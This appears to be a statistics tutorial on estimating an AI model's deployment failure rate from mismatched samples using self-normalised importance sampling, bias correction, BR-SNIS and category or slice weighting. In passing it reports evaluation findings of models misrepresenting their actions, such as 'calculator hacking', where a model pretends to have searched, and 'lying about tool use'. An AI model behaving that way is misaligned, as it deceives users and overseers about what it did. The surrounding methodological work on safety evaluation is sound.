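# Estimating an AI model's failure rate in deployment from samples drawn elsewhere: self-normalised importance sampling and control variates

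## The failure rate in deployment and the samples at hand

The failure rate of an AI model in deployment is the probability that one of its outputs counts as a failure, given the prompts that real users send and the way the deployed system generates responses. Developers and outside evaluators want this number before release, so they usually work from other samples: a test set full of difficult prompts, the logs of an older model, or responses from a copy of the model altered to misbehave. Importance sampling is the standard statistical correction for this mismatch. It gives more weight to samples that are more common in deployment than in the data at hand, gives less weight to those that are rarer, and then takes the weighted average. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so an evaluator can use weights known only up to a constant factor. Evaluators can remove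 some of the remaining noise with control variates, which are quantities whose average they already know or can easily estimate.

### What the failure rate averages over

A language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so both the prompt and the response vary. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, and f(x, y) for the failure indicator, which is 1 if a judge calls the output a failure and 0 if not. The target distribution p describes deployment: p(x) is the share of traffic that prompt x makes up, and p(y | x) is the probability that the deployed model answers x with y. The failure rate is then

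μ = Σ p(x) p(y | x) f(x, y),

summed over all prompts and responses.

With the prompt fixed, the average is only over responses, and it equals the probability that the model fails on that prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) both estimate this probability. One prompt's failure probability is a poor substitute for μ, because Angell and colleagues found that even non-adversarial rewordings of a query could change it by several orders of magnitude.

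The average over prompts also doesn't show how failures are distributed among them. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could come from a model that fails on every prompt with that probability, or from one that always fails on one prompt in 10,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which averages over both inputs and responses, reports a pattern closer to the second. In one family of maths word problems, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when one parameter was 2/7.

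The evaluator also has to say which traffic p stands for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts failure rates at OpenAI by using a new model to regenerate the next response in old ChatGPT conversations. The conversations excluded enterprise accounts, API use, temporary chats and chats with file attachments, and graders labelled only the final assistant turn. The resulting rates are therefore per turn and apply only to the kinds of traffic included. The rate per conversation, or the rate for the excluded business customers, would be a different quantity.

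The judge may be a person, a written rule or another model. It fixes what f is, and no weighting repairs its decisions. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge that scores a response 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted 0.75 and above as harmful; a different cut-off would have defined a different failure rate. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, shows how much can hang on this. Broadwater took 9,000 responses from each of two open-weight models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, and applied three definitions of failure to the same labels:

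| What counts as a failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Also failing to refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma looks worse throughout, but anyone quoting "how much worse" is mostly quoting the definition.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Test prompts seldom resemble deployment traffic. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluation consists of real user prompts that had already led a model to behave badly. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 21% of the harassment prompts in that set, while harassment appeared in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns in production. The test-set rate is about 330 times the production rate. An evaluator could divide by this ratio if it were constant, but the two rates do not reliably move together. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the test-set rate for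 help with violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns.

In the simplest version of this problem, which statisticians call covariate shift, the mix of prompts changes but the chance of failure on each prompt stays the same. The problem is milder with public chat logs than with adversarial test sets. Williams and colleagues made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, that were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger on the six categories most tied to agentic work, such as lying about tool use, than on the rest. WildChat contains few conversations of that sort, and reweighting can't add prompts that are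 missing from the data.

Responses can come from the wrong distribution even when the prompts are right. An evaluator may have thousands of human-labelled responses from last year's model, or responses from the right model under different decoding settings. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, changes the failure rate in ways that are hard to predict. In Broadwater's calibration runs, the failure rate of a Gemma model rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In a separate comparison, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8.

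Differences in the surrounding software can do the same. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns, but the rate in production was 35.2 per 100,000. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between their test environment and the production system. Importance weights would correct such an error only if someone could compute each response's probability in both environments.

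The evaluator can also create the mismatch on purpose. If failures are too rare to turn up in ordinary sampling, it makes sense to sample where they are common and then give those samples less weight. Kim and colleagues sample failure-prone inputs more often, and Angell and colleagues draw responses from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Importance sampling is attractive for rare failures mainly because ordinary sampling would need a very large number of samples.

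### The cost of direct sampling

Suppose an evaluator can sample from deployment itself and simply counts failures. With a true rate ε and n independent samples, the observed share of failures has variance ε(1 − ε)/n. Its standard error relative to the rate is therefore

√((1 − ε) / (nε)) ≈ 1/√(nε).

The product nε is the expected number of failures, so precision depends almost entirely on how many failures the evaluator sees. Owen (2018) works out in *Monte Carlo* that a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, or n ≈ 100/ε samples. That is a million samples at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten million at 1 in 100,000, and 100 billion at 1 in a billion.

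In Broadwater's set-up, generating and judging each sample took about 1,800 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers charge for model use), so a million samples would take 1.8 billion. Estimating the chance of failure separately for each prompt multiplies that total by the number of prompts.

A small sample gives an imprecise failure rate, and when failures are rare it tends to contain none. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. With one response per request, built by always taking the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced harmful output. With 10,000 random responses per request, 74% produced it at least once. Williams and colleagues concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations with their own method would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing such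 a failure at least once is about 10%.

Even a very low failure rate matters when a model handles many queries. A model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, fails once a day on average.

### Weighting the samples

Let z stand for a sample, meaning a prompt together with its response, and let q be the proposal distribution, the one from which the samples actually came. The importance weight of a sample is w(z) = p(z)/q(z). It splits into a factor for the prompt and a factor for the response, p(x)/q(x) times p(y | x)/q(y | x), so an evaluator who has the right model but the wrong prompts needs only the first factor. The plain importance-sampling estimate rests on multiplying and dividing by q:

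μ = Σ p(z) f(z)

= Σ q(z) · [p(z)/q(z)] · f(z)

= the expected value of w(z) f(z) when z comes from q.

So the evaluator draws n samples from q and averages w times f over them. Each product has expected value μ, so the average does too, at every sample size. Bias is the difference between an estimator's average value, over many repetitions at a given sample size, and the true value, so this estimate is unbiased.

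Suppose 99% of deployment prompts are ordinary and 1% are adversarial, and the test set holds 1,000 of each. The judge finds 100 failures, all on adversarial prompts, so the raw failure rate is 5%. An ordinary prompt has weight 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and an adversarial one has weight 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The plain estimate is therefore 100 × 0.02 / 2,000, or 0.1%. One additional failure on an ordinary prompt would add 1.98/2,000, roughly doubling the estimate.

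The method predates widespread computing. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, finds the same rewriting of the integral in a June 1949 paper by Herman Kahn, one of a group of scientists studying how neutrons and gamma rays weaken as they pass through thick shields. Kahn and Gerald Goertzel first called it "quota sampling", then dropped the name because statisticians already used it for something else. W. Edwards Deming pointed out at the time that survey researchers had long used the idea under the name sampling with probability in proportion to size. By 1953 Kahn and Marshall, in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, were addressing the general problem, which evaluators still face, of getting a fixed accuracy from fewer samples.

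The plain estimate needs exact weights, and often the evaluator has only numbers proportional to them. The unknown factor between the two is the normalising constant. In the example, someone might know just that ordinary prompts should count 99 times as much as adversarial ones, and use weights of 99 and 1. Those are 50 times too large, and the plain estimate comes out at 5% instead of 0.1%. The self-normalised estimate removes the factor by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

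self-normalised estimate = Σ w f / Σ w.

With weights of 99 and 1 this gives 100/100,000, which is again 0.1%. The estimate is somewhat biased in small samples because the denominator is now random too, but it is still consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows. LLorente and Martino (2026), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, note that in many applications it is the only version anyone can compute.

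Both estimates depend on coverage, the extent to which the proposal q reaches the regions that matter under the target p. For the plain estimate, q must be positive wherever p times f is positive, so that every failure that can happen in deployment has some chance of appearing in the sample. For the self-normalised estimate, q must be positive wherever p is, even where the model never fails, because the sum of the weights has to represent all of the deployment traffic.

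Removing the ordinary prompts from the example leaves 1,000 adversarial ones with 100 failures. Each now has an exact weight of 0.01. The plain estimate is still 0.1%, which is correct if ordinary prompts never cause failures. The self-normalised estimate is 10%, because the equal weights cancel and leave the failure rate on adversarial prompts.

An evaluator who relies on the weaker condition must know in advance where the model does not fail. The stronger condition, which Owen calls a "safe harbour", works for any f, but it is only a minimum requirement. A proposal can meet it and still give some common kind of failure a positive but tiny probability, a fault that Yang and colleagues call under-coverage. Such failures then appear rarely and carry enormous weights when they do, so the estimate can have a very high variance even when the sample contains many failures of other kinds.

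Effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is the usual summary of how uneven the weights are. It lies between 1 and n. If the weights were unrelated to f, it would be the number of equally weighted samples whose average has the same variance as the weighted average. In the example with both kinds of prompt, the 2,000 samples have an effective size of about 1,020.

In an example from Owen, a low effective sample size revealed a bad proposal. The task was to estimate the chance that a ten-step software project, with random step lengths, takes more than 70 days. Stretching every step fourfold made long projects common, but 10,000 samples had an effective size of 4.9, and one of them held 43% of the total weight. Stretching only the four steps on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, worked far better. With 200,000 samples, the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error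 of about 1% of that and a variance about 1,200 times lower than direct sampling would have given. The effective sample size was still only about 7,470, because the formula depends only on the weights and not on which projects ran past 70 days.

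## The self-normalised estimate, its bias and its consistency

The self-normalised estimate divides the average of w times f by the average of w. Its main advantages and drawbacks relative to the plain estimate come from that random denominator. Below, E_q[·] and E_p[·] are expected values over the proposal q and the deployment distribution p, and w is the exact weight p/q.

### Why the constant cancels and the estimate converges

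Suppose the evaluator can compute only c·w, where c is positive and unknown. Then

self-normalised estimate = Σ c w f / Σ c w = Σ w f / Σ w.

The constant c multiplies both sums and cancels, so it doesn't affect the estimate. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, notes that this holds whether the missing constant belongs to p, q or both. But the constant must be the same for all samples. If the weights are too large by a factor of 2 for one prompt and 5 for another, dividing by the overall sum doesn't correct the prompts' relative weights.

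The estimate is consistent because of the law of large numbers, which makes the average of many independent draws converge to their expected value. The average of wf converges to E_q[wf] = μ. The average of w converges to E_q[w] = Σ q · (p/q) = Σ p = 1, as long as q is positive wherever p is. The ratio of the two averages therefore converges to μ. For a general f, Bouchard-Côté's *Monte Carlo methods* gives the condition that w|f| must have a finite expected value. A failure indicator always meets this condition, because wf is never larger than w, whose expected value is 1.

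If q misses part of the deployment traffic, the average weight converges to the fraction of traffic that q covers, and the estimate converges to the failure rate within the covered traffic. This is why the test set of adversarial prompts alone gave 10% instead of 0.1%. Adding more adversarial prompts would make the estimate more precise but leave it near 10%.

Convergence can also be slow. The error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n only if the average squared weight, E_q[w²], is finite. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two exponential distributions that carries over to conversation length. Suppose lengths are exponentially distributed in deployment and in the test data, and the weights correct for length alone. If the test conversations average at most half the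 length of the deployed ones, E_q[w²] is infinite. The estimate still converges, but a 1/√n error bar doesn't apply. Real conversations have a maximum length, so the true E_q[w²] is finite, but it may be so large that the error bar is still not useful.

### Deriving the bias and the variance

There is no simple formula for the exact bias or variance of a ratio at a given n, as Bouchard-Côté remarks, so the standard results are approximations from a Taylor expansion. Write A for the average of wf and B for the average of w. The error of the estimate is

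A/B − μ = (A − μB)/B = D/B, where D = (1/n) Σ w(f − μ).

D has expected value μ − μ·1 = 0, so if the denominator were always exactly 1 the estimate would be unbiased. In a large sample B is close to 1, and 1/B is approximately 1 − (B − 1). Therefore

error ≈ D − D(B − 1).

The first term averages to zero. The second averages to minus the covariance of D and B. Different samples are independent, so only the products within a single sample contribute, and the covariance is E_q[w(f − μ) · w]/n. This gives the leading bias:

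bias ≈ −E_q[w²(f − μ)]/n.

For the variance, D is typically of size 1/√n while D(B − 1) is of size 1/n, so D dominates in large samples:

variance ≈ E_q[w²(f − μ)²]/n.

An online note, *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Methods*, derives the same variance by neglecting a remainder of order 1/n. This omission is harmless for the variance, but the remainder contains all of the bias.

The direction of the bias is easier to see after a change of notation. Since q times w is p, E_q[w²(f − μ)] equals E_p[w(f − μ)], the covariance between weight and failure in deployment. Let w_F be the average weight of failing outputs in deployment and w_S the average weight of the others. Then

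bias ≈ μ(1 − μ)(w_S − w_F)/n.

Deliberately oversampling failures gives them small weights, so w_F is below w_S and the estimate is too high on average. Samples from a source that fails less often than the deployed system, such as a more cautious older model, usually make it too low on average. In the extreme case of n = 1, the sample's weight cancels, so the estimate equals f and its average is the failure rate under the proposal.

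### A population with two types of output

Suppose a model produces two types of output. The first always counts as a failure and makes up 10% of deployment, so μ = 0.1. The second never fails. The proposal draws both types equally often, so the weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the failing type and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the other. With two samples there are only three possible results:

| Sample | Probability | Self-normalised estimate | Plain estimate |
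|---|---|---|---|
| Two failures | 1/4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No failures | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The self-normalised estimate averages three times the true rate. Almost all of the excess comes from the samples with two failures. The weights in those samples are equal, so they cancel and the estimate is 1.

The bias formula needs E_q[w²(f − μ)], which is ½ · 0.04 · 0.9 − ½ · 3.24 · 0.1 = −0.144. The predicted average is therefore 0.1 + 0.144/n:

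| n | Actual average, self-normalised | Predicted average | Average, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.244 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.172 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.114 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1015 | 0.1014 | 0.1 |

The prediction is poor when n is 1 or 2 and good once n reaches about 10. Even at n = 10, about a quarter of the bias comes from the 1% of sets of ten samples that contain nine or ten failures.

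In the variance, the constant divided by n is ½ · 0.04 · 0.81 + ½ · 3.24 · 0.01 = 0.0324 for the self-normalised estimate and E_q[w²f²] − μ² = 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01 for the plain estimate. The self-normalised estimate therefore needs a little over three times as many samples for the same precision. Both have lower variance than sampling from deployment, where the constant is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09.

The variance formula needs more samples than the bias formula to become accurate. At n = 10 it predicts a standard deviation of 0.057, but the actual value is 0.080, so the true variance is about twice the predicted one. Owen warns in a 2025 paper that the formula gives the variance of an approximation to the estimate, which need not be close to the variance of the estimate itself. An evaluator who uses the formula to compute an error bar from a dozen samples will probably make it too short.

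The opposite bias appears if the proposal undersamples failures. If the deployment failure rate is still 10% but only 1% of samples are failures, each failure has a weight of 10, and the self-normalised estimate averages 0.092 at n = 100. More than a third of these sets of 100 samples contain no failures and give an estimate of zero.

### When the bias matters

The bias is usually minor for a single estimate from a few hundred samples. In the two-type population, the bias is 0.144/n and the standard error is 0.18/√n, so the ratio of bias to standard error is 0.8/√n. At n = 100, the bias is 8% of the standard error and adds less than 1% to the mean squared error (the variance plus the squared bias).

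General guarantees are much weaker than this. *BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues, 2022) quotes a theorem that limits the bias to 12κ/n for any f between −1 and 1. For exact weights, κ is E_q[w²], which is roughly n divided by the effective sample size. In the two-type population κ is 1.64, so at n = 10 the theorem allows a bias of almost 2 in a quantity that cannot exceed 1, while the true bias is 0.018. The theorem confirms that the bias shrinks like 1/n, but the Taylor formula gives an auditor a better estimate of its size.

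Bias becomes serious when someone averages many estimates from small samples, because averaging reduces independent noise but not a bias the estimates share. Suppose an evaluator takes 1,000 prompts, draws ten responses to each, computes a self-normalised estimate for every prompt and averages the results. If every prompt behaved like the two-type population, the average would have a standard error of about 0.0025 and a bias of 0.018, about seven times as large, so a conventional 95% interval would almost never contain the true rate.

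Deligiannidis and colleagues discuss this problem as one of nested expectations. When the inner bias shrinks like 1/n, the best split of C samples between prompts and responses gives a mean squared error that falls like C^(−2/3). With an unbiased inner estimate, it falls like C^(−1). Cutting the root mean squared error to a tenth therefore takes about 1,000 times as many samples in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

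Pooling all 10,000 responses into one numerator and one denominator avoids the problem, because n is then 10,000 and the bias is about 0.00001. But pooling requires the unknown constant to be the same for every prompt. If it differs between prompts, the evaluator must normalise each prompt separately and deal with the bias.

One simple remedy is to estimate the bias from the samples and subtract it. Replacing μ in the formula by the estimate μ̂ gives

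estimated bias = −Σ w²(f − μ̂) / (Σ w)²,

in which the unknown constant cancels again. In the two-type population with ten samples, subtracting this brings the average down from 0.118 to 0.099, and in this case it also reduces the standard deviation, from 0.080 to 0.065. It can't help when every sample is a failure. Then μ̂ is 1, every f − μ̂ is zero, and the estimated bias is zero too.

### Choosing between the plain and the self-normalised estimate

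If the weights contain an unknown constant, the evaluator must use the self-normalised estimate. In his 2018 lectures, Owen considers this estimate strongest as a replacement for acceptance-rejection, a method that keeps each sample with a probability proportional to its weight and discards the rest. Unlike acceptance-rejection, the self-normalised estimate does not need a known upper limit on the weights.

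When the weights are known exactly, an evaluator can use either estimate. One argument for the self-normalised estimate is that it is always a possible failure rate. As Llorente and Martino point out, it is a weighted average of the observed values of f, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. The plain estimate can fall outside that range. For example, if an evaluator estimates the success rate in the two-type population and draws two successes, each with weight 1.8, the plain estimate is (1.8 + 1.8)/2, or 180%.

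Self-normalising also gives the same failure rate whether one counts failures directly or counts successes and subtracts their rate from 1, because the two self-normalised rates always add up to 1. The two plain rates add up to the average weight, which varies from sample to sample, so the plain estimate can depend heavily on which outcome is counted. In the two-type population, its variance constant is 0.01 for the failure rate and 0.81 for the success rate, so estimating the success rate and subtracting it from 1 gives nine times the standard error of counting failures. The self-normalised constant is 0.0324 either way.

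To compare precision in general, subtract one variance from the other:

self-normalised variance − plain variance ≈ μ²(1 + κ − 2w_F)/n.

Self-normalising is the more precise choice when w_F, the average weight of failures in deployment, is greater than (1 + κ)/2. If the weights are unrelated to failure, w_F equals κ, which is never less than 1, so self-normalising is at least as precise as the plain estimate. This may happen when, for example, a test set has a different mix of languages from deployment but the model fails equally often in all of them. If the evaluator has chosen the proposal to produce failures, w_F is small and the plain estimate is more precise, as in the two-type population, where w_F is 0.2 and the threshold is 1.32.

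The reason is that D, the leading error of the self-normalised estimate, equals (A − μ) − μ(B − 1), which is the plain estimate's error minus μ times the error in the average weight. Self-normalising therefore amounts to using the weights as a control variate. The subtraction helps if the two errors tend to rise and fall together. When failures have small weights, the errors tend to move in opposite directions and the subtraction adds noise.

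In Owen's software project from the previous section, the plain estimate had a relative standard error of about 1.1%. Putting the project's figures into the formula gives about 1.6% for a self-normalised estimate from the same samples. The evaluator would need roughly twice as many samples to get back to 1.1%.

### The limit for rare failures

The plain estimate can in principle have zero variance. If the proposal generates only failures, in the same proportions as deployment does, then q = p/μ on every failure. Every sample then has weight μ, so the estimate is exactly μ. An evaluator can't use this proposal directly, because computing the weights would require knowing μ, but can try to get close to it.

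The self-normalised estimate has a lower limit on its variance that no proposal can beat. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, so

E_q[w²(f − μ)²] ≥ (E_q[w|f − μ|])² = (E_p[|f − μ|])².

For a failure indicator, |f − μ| is 1 − μ with probability μ, and μ with probability 1 − μ. Its average is 2μ(1 − μ). The standard error is therefore at least 2μ(1 − μ)/√n, and relative to μ it is at least

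2(1 − μ)/√n ≈ 2/√n

when failures are rare. That is 9% at n = 500. A relative error of 10% needs 400 samples, and 1% needs 40,000.

Equality holds only if w|f − μ| is the same for every sample, so q must be proportional to p|f − μ|. Failures and successes then each receive a total mass proportional to μ(1 − μ). The best proposal for a self-normalised estimate therefore puts half of its mass on failures, however rare they are in deployment. The proposal in the two-type population already does this, so its variance constant of (2 · 0.1 · 0.9)² = 0.0324 is the smallest that any proposal could give.

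The factor of 2 arises because a self-normalised estimate compares the total weight of the failures with the total weight of the successes, and the evaluator has to estimate both from the sample. When half of the samples are failures and half are successes, each total has a relative standard error of 1/√n. One more failure in the sample means one fewer success, so the two errors have opposite signs and add up to 2/√n in the ratio. The plain estimate with exact weights has only the error in the failures, because it treats the overall total as known.

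Let r be the share of samples that are failures, and suppose that the proposal keeps the deployment proportions within the failures and within the successes. For rare failures, the relative standard error is then √((1 − r)/(rn)) for the plain estimate and 1/√(r(1 − r)n) for the self-normalised one. At n = 500 this gives:

| Share of samples that fail | Plain | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
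| 10% | 13.4% | 14.9% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 8.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 14.9% |
| 99% | 0.45% | 44.9% |

Self-normalising barely worsens the estimate as long as failures are a small minority of the samples. Once failures make up more than half of the samples, a proposal that produces even more of them improves the plain estimate but worsens the self-normalised one. The figures in the plain column are optimistic, because a real proposal will favour some kinds of failure over others, which makes the weights uneven and adds variance.

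If the proposal yields only failures, f is always 1, so the self-normalised estimate is Σw/Σw = 1 at every sample size, whatever the true failure rate is. The same can happen with a proposal that yields a few successes. If 99.9% of its samples are failures, there is a 61% chance that a set of 500 contains no successes. The estimate is then 1, and its estimated standard error is zero because f never differs from μ̂. An auditor should therefore ask how many successes, as well as failures, went into a self-normalised estimate.

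Evaluators can easily make this mistake, because much of the advice on choosing proposals is meant for the plain estimate. *Generalizing self-normalized importance sampling with couplings* (Branchini and Elvira, 2024) says that the most widely used methods for automatically improving a proposal do not account for the self-normalisation of the final estimate. The best proposal for the self-normalised estimate is also awkward to use, because it depends on μ. *Looking elsewhere* (Misery, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) applies self-normalised weights to simulations of quantum systems. It uses the best proposal only as a benchmark and tunes a simpler family of proposals instead. LLorente and Martino suggest substituting a current estimate of μ and repeating the process.

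When failures are rare, the self-normalised estimate needs far fewer samples than direct sampling, even at its limit. For a relative error of 10% at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 400 samples instead of a million. The limit matters mainly to an evaluator who has an excellent proposal and exact weights, and that evaluator can use the plain estimate instead.

Owen's 2025 method gets past this limit when the constant of p is unknown by using two proposals. For a failure indicator, one proposal is aimed at failures and the other at successes. Samples from the first are used to estimate F, the total unnormalised probability of all failures, and samples from the second are used to estimate S, the same total for successes. The failure rate is F/(F + S), and the unknown constant cancels because it multiplies both totals. Each total has a plain importance sampling estimate, whose variance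 can approach zero.

The method requires exact probabilities under both proposals, or at least the ratio of their normalising constants, and a good proposal for successes. When failures are rare, nearly all of deployment consists of successes, so the second proposal has to resemble p almost everywhere. This will be difficult for an evaluator who has unnormalised weights because sampling from anything like p is hard.

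### Reducing the bias by resampling

BR-SNIS, short for bias-reduced self-normalised importance sampling, reuses samples and weights that the evaluator already has. Cardoso and colleagues divide them into small pools and process the pools in sequence:

1. Pick one sample as the current state.
2. Put the current state into a pool with N − 1 fresh samples from the proposal.
3. Compute the self-normalised estimate for that pool.
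4. Choose one member of the pool at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and make it the new current state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the samples run out. Discard the estimates from the early pools and average the rest.

Step 4 is more likely to select samples with high weights, so the current state gradually comes to follow the deployment distribution p instead of the proposal q. Each pool then contains one draw from p and N − 1 draws from q. The probability of getting a particular pool is its probability when all N draws come from q, multiplied by its average weight. The average weight is also the denominator of the self-normalised estimate, so it cancels in the expected value and leaves the expected value of the plain numerator, which is μ.

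The two-type population gives an example of the cancellation. With one draw from p and one from q, the chance of two failures is 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance of one of each type is 0.5. The estimate is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so its average is 0.05 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.1, which is the true failure rate. The average estimate from the first pool is not exact, because that pool's starting state comes from q. With pools of two, the average estimates from successive pools are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.125, so the bias halves at every step.

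Cardoso and colleagues prove that if the weights have an upper limit, each pool multiplies the bias by at most (2ω − 1)/(2ω + N − 2), where ω is the largest exact weight. This factor is 0.72 for the pools of two above, so the guarantee is conservative. The guarantee is also weak when some weights are extreme. With a largest weight of 10,000 and pools of 129, the factor is 0.994, and it can take more than 200 pools, or about 28,000 samples, to guarantee that the state is reasonably close to p.

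In the paper's main numerical test, the target was a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions in seven dimensions, and each estimate used 16,384 samples. Over a million repetitions, BR-SNIS reduced the bias by a factor of almost 10 and raised the mean squared error by about 20%. These runs kept only the last pool of each pass and averaged over many passes, with the samples reshuffled between passes. Discarding only the first five-eighths of the pools left about a third of the original bias and raised the mean squared error by 10%. These results are somewhat worse than the abstract's claim of less bias "without increasing the variance".

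BR-SNIS adds only arithmetic. It needs no new model outputs, weights or judgements, which account for nearly all of the expense with a language model. It is seldom worthwhile for one pooled failure rate, because the bias is already small relative to the noise and a 20% increase in mean squared error matters. It is better suited to an evaluation that normalises 1,000 prompts separately, because averaging across prompts reduces the added noise but not the bias. With ten responses per prompt, though, it can use only a few small pools, so subtracting the estimated bias is a sensible first attempt.

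Deligiannidis and colleagues study a method that removes the bias. It uses shared random numbers to run two chains of samples until they meet, and corrects the estimate using the differences between them. They prove that, under conditions that do not require the weights to have an upper limit, the method's efficiency can approach that of the ordinary self-normalised estimate.

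## Weighting test prompts to match deployment traffic

An evaluator who tests the deployed model on prompts that don't match deployment traffic needs only the prompt weight, p(x)/q(x). Most prompts in a log occur only once, so evaluators can't look up either probability for an individual prompt. They instead estimate the ratio from something coarser than the exact text, such as a category, a few yes-or-no features, a classifier's score or a numerical summary of the prompt's meaning. The coarsest methods need the least data, and their mistakes are the easiest to see.

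### Known category shares

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 prompts in three categories, and usage logs give each category's share of deployment traffic. A prompt's weight is its category's share of deployment divided by the category's share of the test set:

| Category | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Share of deployment | Weight | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
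| Ordinary | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 97% | 1.617 | 0.485 points |
| Borderline | 300 | 15 | 5% | 2.9% | 0.097 | 0.145 points |
| Adversarial | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.1% | 0.010 | 0.040 points |

The raw failure rate is 58 in 1,000, or 5.8%, while the weighted estimate is 0.67%. The weights use the test set's actual shares, so they add up to exactly 1,000 and the plain and self-normalised estimates are the same. Survey statisticians call this procedure post-stratification.

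Write P for a category's share of deployment, r for its failure rate in the test set and m for its number of test prompts. Then

standard error = √(Σ P² r(1 − r)/m) ≈ 0.28 percentage points.

The ordinary prompts account for 98% of the sum under the root, so the estimate's precision depends almost entirely on the three failures among them. A fourth ordinary failure would raise the estimate to 0.83%, while one more adversarial failure would raise it by only 0.001 percentage points. The effective sample size is about 637, but at a failure rate of 0.67%, that many equally weighted samples would contain only about four failures on average. Halving the standard error would take about 2,400 ordinary prompts instead of 600, and extra adversarial prompts would hardly reduce it.

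The method needs accurate shares, especially for categories in which the model often fails. Suppose the evaluator sorts the logs with a classifier that mislabels 1% of ordinary prompts as adversarial. The adversarial share then appears to be 1.07% instead of 0.1%, and the estimate rises from 0.67% to 1.05%. That error is larger than the standard error, and a bigger test set would not reduce it.

The test prompts in each category must also be typical of that category in deployment. Suppose the test set contains only opening messages, but a tenth of ordinary deployment prompts come late in long conversations, where the model fails 3% of the time. The true failure rate is then 0.91%, but a reader could not tell this from the three-category table.

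### Slices chosen by the evaluator

Finer categories would help, but their number grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are prompts in the example. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use many features without needing test prompts for every combination. The evaluator supplies a labelled test set, an unlabelled sample from deployment and a set of "slicing functions", which are short yes-or-no rules applied to each sample. For a chatbot, they might check whether the prompt is in English, whether the conversation is long or whether the model has access to tools.

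Let g_i(x) be 1 if prompt x belongs to slice i and −1 if it doesn't. The weight takes the form

w(x) ∝ exp(Σ δ_i g_i(x) + Σ δ_ij g_i(x) g_j(x)),

where the second sum covers pairs of slices that the evaluator expects to be related. The method chooses the coefficients δ to maximise the average exponent over the deployment sample, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(exponent) over the test prompts. At the maximum, every slice is as common in the weighted test set as in the deployment sample, and the same is true of every modelled pair.

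The rules can be rough. In a test on toxic comments, Chen and colleagues replaced human annotations of which groups a comment mentioned with keyword searches, and the estimated accuracy was still within about 0.1 percentage points of the true accuracy. Evaluators can also specify how often they expect each rule to be wrong, and the method adjusts the weights accordingly.

Slices also let the evaluator ignore differences that don't matter. Suppose every test prompt ends with a formatting instruction that no real user writes. An evaluator who weights exact prompts would then have to give every test prompt a weight of zero, even if the instruction has no effect on failures. Defining the slices without reference to the instruction avoids this problem, but only if the evaluator is right that the instruction has no effect.

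The main danger is omitting a relevant slice. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting bias that depends on how much the relevant features left out of the slices differ between the two sources. This bias doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Using mostly ordinary sentence pairs, they estimated a model's accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to catch models that rely on word overlap. With one slice for word overlap, the estimate was wrong by 16.9 percentage points. Adding three more groups of slices in turn reduced the error to 11.8, 6.9 and then 5.9 points, and adding a classifier's output as another slice reduced it to 0.6. They needed the HANS labels to measure these errors, so an evaluator without deployment labels would not know whether the current slices gave an error of 17 points or 0.6.

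### Classifier odds

A classifier can look for differences that the evaluator hasn't thought of. The evaluator pools n_q test prompts with n_p deployment prompts and trains a classifier to estimate c(x), the probability that prompt x came from deployment. By Bayes' rule,

c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = (n_p/n_q) · p(x)/q(x).
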